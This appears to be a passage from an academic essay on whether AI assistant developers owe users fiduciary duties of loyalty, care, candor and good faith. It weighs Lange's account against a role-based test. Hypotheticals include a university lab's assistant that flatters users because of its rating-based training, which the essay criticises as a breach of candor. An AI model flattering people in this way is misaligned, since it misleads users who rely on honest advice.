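Lange joins an older argument about social media. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), Balkin proposed that some online companies should have duties like those of doctors and lawyers, who may not use what they know about clients against them. The duties would vary with the service and how dependent it makes users, and would hold even without a contractual promise. In *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (2018), Balkin added that companies shouldn't use people's data to addict or manipulate them. He acknowledged that targeted advertising puts a company in a "perpetual conflict of interest" with its users, but opposed banning it.

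The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) attacked the proposal the next year in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They feared that it would encourage complacency about the power of large platforms. They gave their main objections in a shorter piece, *Symposium*. Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, and its directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. The company supplies a communications network, not expert advice, so it can do its job without most of the data it collects. Over two-thirds of its users didn't know that it classified their interests and traits, which makes it hard to say that they consented to it.

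Tuch answers the first objection with corporate law. Directors must pursue profit within the law, so if the law required Facebook to be loyal to its users, its directors would have to comply. Goldman Sachs's directors owe duties to its shareholders, yet the bank also owes fiduciary duties to customers for whom it manages over $1 trillion. When the toy retailer eToys sued the bank over its stock offering, Goldman didn't argue that duties to shareholders diluted whatever it owed eToys. Tuch also thinks that a strong temptation to exploit people is a reason to impose fiduciary duties, not a reason they can't exist. He agrees with Khan and Pozen that strict duties might force companies to change how they make money, but thinks that change could be desirable.

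Lange restricts his account to extended use of AI assistants, which answers the objection about expertise rather well. An assistant that advises someone on a lease does give individual advice, and it needs to know about her finances. Grimmelmann had already argued in *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary* that fiduciary principles suit some platform activities but not others, which supports drawing the boundary by activity.

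The narrower scope does less to address divided loyalties. Subscribers pay for their assistants, unlike Facebook's users, but most people who use ChatGPT don't subscribe, and advertisers now pay for some of their conversations. Tuch's reply doesn't help Lange much either, because it relies on directors' legal duties, whereas Lange describes moral duties and internal procedures that a board could abandon after a bad quarter. To benefit from Tuch's argument, he would need a statute that made them binding.

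Khan and Pozen also worried that lawmakers would adopt fiduciary duties instead of breaking up companies or banning harmful business models. Lange offers his account as a complement to regulation and competition policy, as did Balkin in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020). The theory allows a legislature to do both, but a company facing a breakup would have a strong incentive to offer to accept a duty of loyalty instead.

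### A helpful feature chosen for retention

The loyalty test and the role-based test can give different results for the same product. Suppose a team adds a wedding checklist that carries over between conversations. The team chooses it only because testers who had it came back more often, and never asks whether it helped them. The checklist does help couples, who miss fewer deadlines.

The checklist fails the role-based test only if the company would keep it after it stopped helping people, for example because it had started to include chores made up to bring them back. Nobody knows yet whether the company would keep it then.

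The loyalty test can be applied before that evidence is available. If the people who chose the checklist are responsible for retention, and no one independent reviewed their choice, they are in the same position as the trustee with the profitable hotel. Lange's looser wording might excuse them, since he also says the conflict exists when engagement and welfare diverge, and here they coincide. But the trustee example suggests a breach of loyalty.

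I think the loyalty test is right about the team, though removing the checklist would be a mistake. If the team approves ten features this way in a year and seven happen to help, the role-based test gives the company a reason to withdraw at most three. All ten decisions fail the loyalty test, which gives the company a reason to change the procedure before the team approves another harmful feature. The role-based test is better for judging the features themselves, because couples shouldn't lose a useful checklist over a fault in how the team approved it.

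### A flattering model with no revenue motive

A hypothetical university lab runs a free assistant on a fixed grant. The lab sells nothing, and extra users only add to its costs. It trained its model on ratings from volunteers, who favored agreement, so the assistant flatters people.

The lab gains nothing from the flattery, so it hasn't been disloyal, but Lange's other duties still apply. The lab breaches the duty of care if it could have monitored for harmful patterns and didn't, even if there turned out to be none. The flattery itself breaches the duty of candor. A warning at sign-up wouldn't fix this, because people forget such warnings or assume the compliment they just received is an exception.

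Under the role-based test, the flattery is at first only a training error. That changes if the staff discover the problem and keep the flattery because they enjoy the high ratings. Keeping it could also fail the loyalty test, if pride counts as one of the lab's own interests.

The accounts differ more if the staff keep the flattery because they sincerely believe that lonely people need praise more than truth. The staff aren't serving themselves, so the loyalty test gives little reason to object. Under the role-based test this is still corruption, because comforting people has displaced helping them honestly. Lange's duty of good faith might cover some such cases, since he says that a trustee breaches it by letting her ideology drive her investments. But he applies the duty to changes made after people have started using a system, and gives developers wide latitude over the original design.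 If the lab had designed the assistant to flatter from the beginning, his main complaint would be about candor.

The role-based test also covers casual users more easily. Someone who asks the lab's assistant about a lease once and never returns still needs an honest answer, but she has not come to rely on it over time, so it is unclear whether Lange's duties extend to her.

### Improving an assistant without asking

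Lange's account deals better with a problem that the role-based test can miss. He imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because the developer thinks this is better for people. The developer expects engagement to fall, but it announces the change, explains its reasons, and goes ahead. The update overrides custom instructions that some users had written for how the assistant should treat them.

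Under the role-based test, the company's acceptance of lower engagement is good evidence that it is guided by users' good. Lange agrees that the company has been loyal and candid, but he finds a breach of good faith because people signed up for an assistant, not for the developer's view of how they should live. That complaint holds even if the view is correct. The role-based test can reach a similar result, since an assistant's defining good includes respect for the user's right to decide, but someone looking only for the influence of money would miss this problem.

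Good faith can conflict with candor when the feature people are used to is flattery. For the ChatGPT users who found GPT-5 cold, good faith is a reason to keep the assistant they had chosen, but candor requires that the assistant stop misleading them. The false praise should go, but candor doesn't require removing jokes, nicknames or a gentle tone. A developer that removes those as well should let people turn them back on.
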